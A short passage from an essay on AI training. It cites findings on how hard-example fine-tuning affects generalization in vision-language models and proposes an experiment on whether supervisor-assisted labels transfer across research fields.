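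Some evidence from image recognition also suggests that training on hard examples can make a model less adaptable. In *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026), fine-tuning a vision-language model on hard images improved its accuracy on similar images by 7.08% but reduced it by 14.07% on ImageNet-R, a test set of images in a different style. Training on images of medium difficulty improved accuracy on similar images without this loss. This is only a loose parallel, because recognizing objects is very different from doing research.

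Researchers could test Radhakrishnan's idea by training a supervisor and student in one field with reliable answers, then testing them in a second field where the researchers know the answers but withhold them. Assisted labels might make transfer easier if the supervisor learns how to examine an argument, a skill that could be useful in both fields, but harder if it learns which debating habits signaled the right answer in the first field. Comparing students trained with and without the help would show which effect is larger, though success in this test wouldn't guarantee success in a field where nobody can check the answers.
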